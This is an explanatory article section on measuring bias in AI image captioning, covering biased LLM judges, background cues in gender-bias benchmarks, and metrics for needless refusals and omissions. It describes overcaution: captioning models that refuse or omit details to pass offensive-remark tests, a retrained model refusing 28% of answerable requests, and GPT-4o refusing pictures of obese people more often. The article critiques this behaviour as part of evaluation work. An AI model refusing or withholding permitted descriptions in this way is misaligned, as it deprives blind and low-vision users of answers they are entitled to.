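A language model used as a judge can detect tone much better than a word list, but it may share the bias it is supposed to measure. If the judge and the captioning model both learned from web text in which remarks on women's looks are routine, the judge may treat such a remark as ordinary description. Choosing a judge from another company won't necessarily help, because its training data may be similar. One check is to change the person's gender in a caption and see whether the verdict changes. "She lights up the room in a fitted blazer" should get the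 same label as "He lights up the room in a fitted blazer".

A judge built for accessibility still needs checking against blind people's ratings. Kim and colleagues based their criteria on studies with blind and low-vision people, but sighted people scored the test examples, and GPT-4o mini scored the examples from which the judge learned those criteria. Agreement with such a judge is therefore indirect evidence of what blind people want.

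Synthetic faces let a developer produce thousands of pairs in an afternoon without anyone having to pose. They are also useful for ordinary pictures of children, for whom consent is harder to arrange. But image generators have their own stereotypes. If a generator gives women heavier makeup than men, a captioning model that correctly mentions the makeup will appear biased. There is also no photographed person to ask about the description. Developers can therefore use synthetic pairs to find problems quickly, then confirm them with photographs of volunteers.

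### When the background changes the score

Real photographs have a different problem, because men and women tend to appear in different surroundings. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota and colleagues measured how much this distorts four well-known tests of gender bias.

The researchers first checked whether a person's gender could be guessed from the surroundings. They reduced each picture to one kind of information, such as a list of its objects or the background with the person blacked out, and trained software to guess the gender from that alone. The software was right 71 to 81 percent of the time from the objects and 58 to 66 percent of the time from the background, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

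The researchers then altered the surroundings but not the person. They blurred the background, blacked out 10 to 30 percent of the objects, or changed the colours or brightness. People who looked at a sample of the altered pictures still recognised the person's gender at least 99.5 percent of the time, so a test of gender bias should have given nearly the same result as before.

The models answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to questions such as whether the person was selfish or could work independently. The bias score and its change were:

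Bias = share of "Yes" answers for men − share of "Yes" answers for women

Change = |original bias − new bias| ÷ |original bias| × 100%

For one model, LLaVA-OneVision, the weakest blur moved the bias on one test from −1.13 to −3.01 percentage points, a change of 166 percent. Blacking out a tenth of the objects shifted the same model's scores by 20 percent on average. Brightness had little connection with gender in most of the tests, and changing it usually made little difference.

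The percentages make the shifts look larger than they are. A move from −1.13 to −3.01 is less than two points, but it is a large percentage change because the original bias was so small. The shifts still matter for comparing models. On one test, Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model to the second most biased when the researchers blacked out objects. A company that picked its model from such a ranking might have chosen one that scored well because of the objects in the test images.

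Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test free of such clues, and recommend reporting how sensitive each bias score is to these changes. Their example shows that this sensitivity needs careful interpretation. They would consider a model with a bias of 0.05 that shifts by 10 percent more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 that shifts by 50 percent. But a 50 percent increase would raise the second model's bias only to 0.045, still below the first model's 0.05.

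Photographing both people in a pair at the same desk removes most of the problem, because the background is then the same. But results from desk photographs may not apply to photographs of holidays and weddings. A developer could use matched pairs to test whether a person's sex changes the caption, then use a sample of ordinary photographs to measure how often remarks occur in practice. Blurring the backgrounds of the matched pairs is an easy extra check. If the gap fell from 5.3 points to 2, something in the background would be contributing to it.

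### Scoring refusals and omissions

A model that answered "Unsure" to every question would have a bias of exactly zero on the test that Hirota and colleagues used. Similarly, a model that captions every portrait "a person" is useless to someone who wants to know what is in the picture, but it will pass any test that counts only offensive remarks. It never calls anyone gorgeous, never guesses an age and treats women and men identically.

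Two more measures expose this:

Rate of needless refusals = answerable requests that the model refused ÷ all answerable requests

Omission rate = relevant details that the model left out ÷ all relevant details

Before they see any output, testers should list the details that matter in each picture and the requests that can be answered from it. For a picture in a clothes shop, the relevant details might be the cut, colour and length of the garment and the build of the person wearing it. Blind and low-vision people should help to write the lists, since they lose any detail that a list leaves out. A request such as "Does he have a beard?" can be answered if his chin is in view. The test should also include some requests that a picture can't answer, such as "Is he gay?", so that a model can't get a perfect score by answering everything.

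These invented results show why a developer needs all the measures:

| Model | Unrequested mentions, women | Unrequested mentions, men | Needless refusals | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes "a person" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses every request about people | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The model in the worked case | 8.4% | 3.1% | 3% | 12% |
| The same model after cautious retraining | 0.9% | 0.7% | 28% | 41% |

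The worked model ranks last if the models are compared only on unrequested mentions. The refusal rate reveals the second model's fault. The first model always produces a caption, so only the omission rate reveals its fault.

The retrained model is the most realistic danger. Its developer could truthfully announce that remarks on women's looks had fallen by almost 90 percent, even though blind users had lost more than a quarter of the answers they should have had. Combining the columns into one score would hide this loss, and would also let thorough descriptions of clothes offset insults. Setting a separate limit for each measure before testing is safer.

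Refusals can be unequal too, as in the test where GPT-4o refused pictures of obese people about five times as often as others. A test for offensive remarks would miss this difference, but the same gap formula can measure it. If a model refuses to describe only the larger person in 40 of 1,000 matched pairs and only the thinner person in 8, the gap is 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 4.5.
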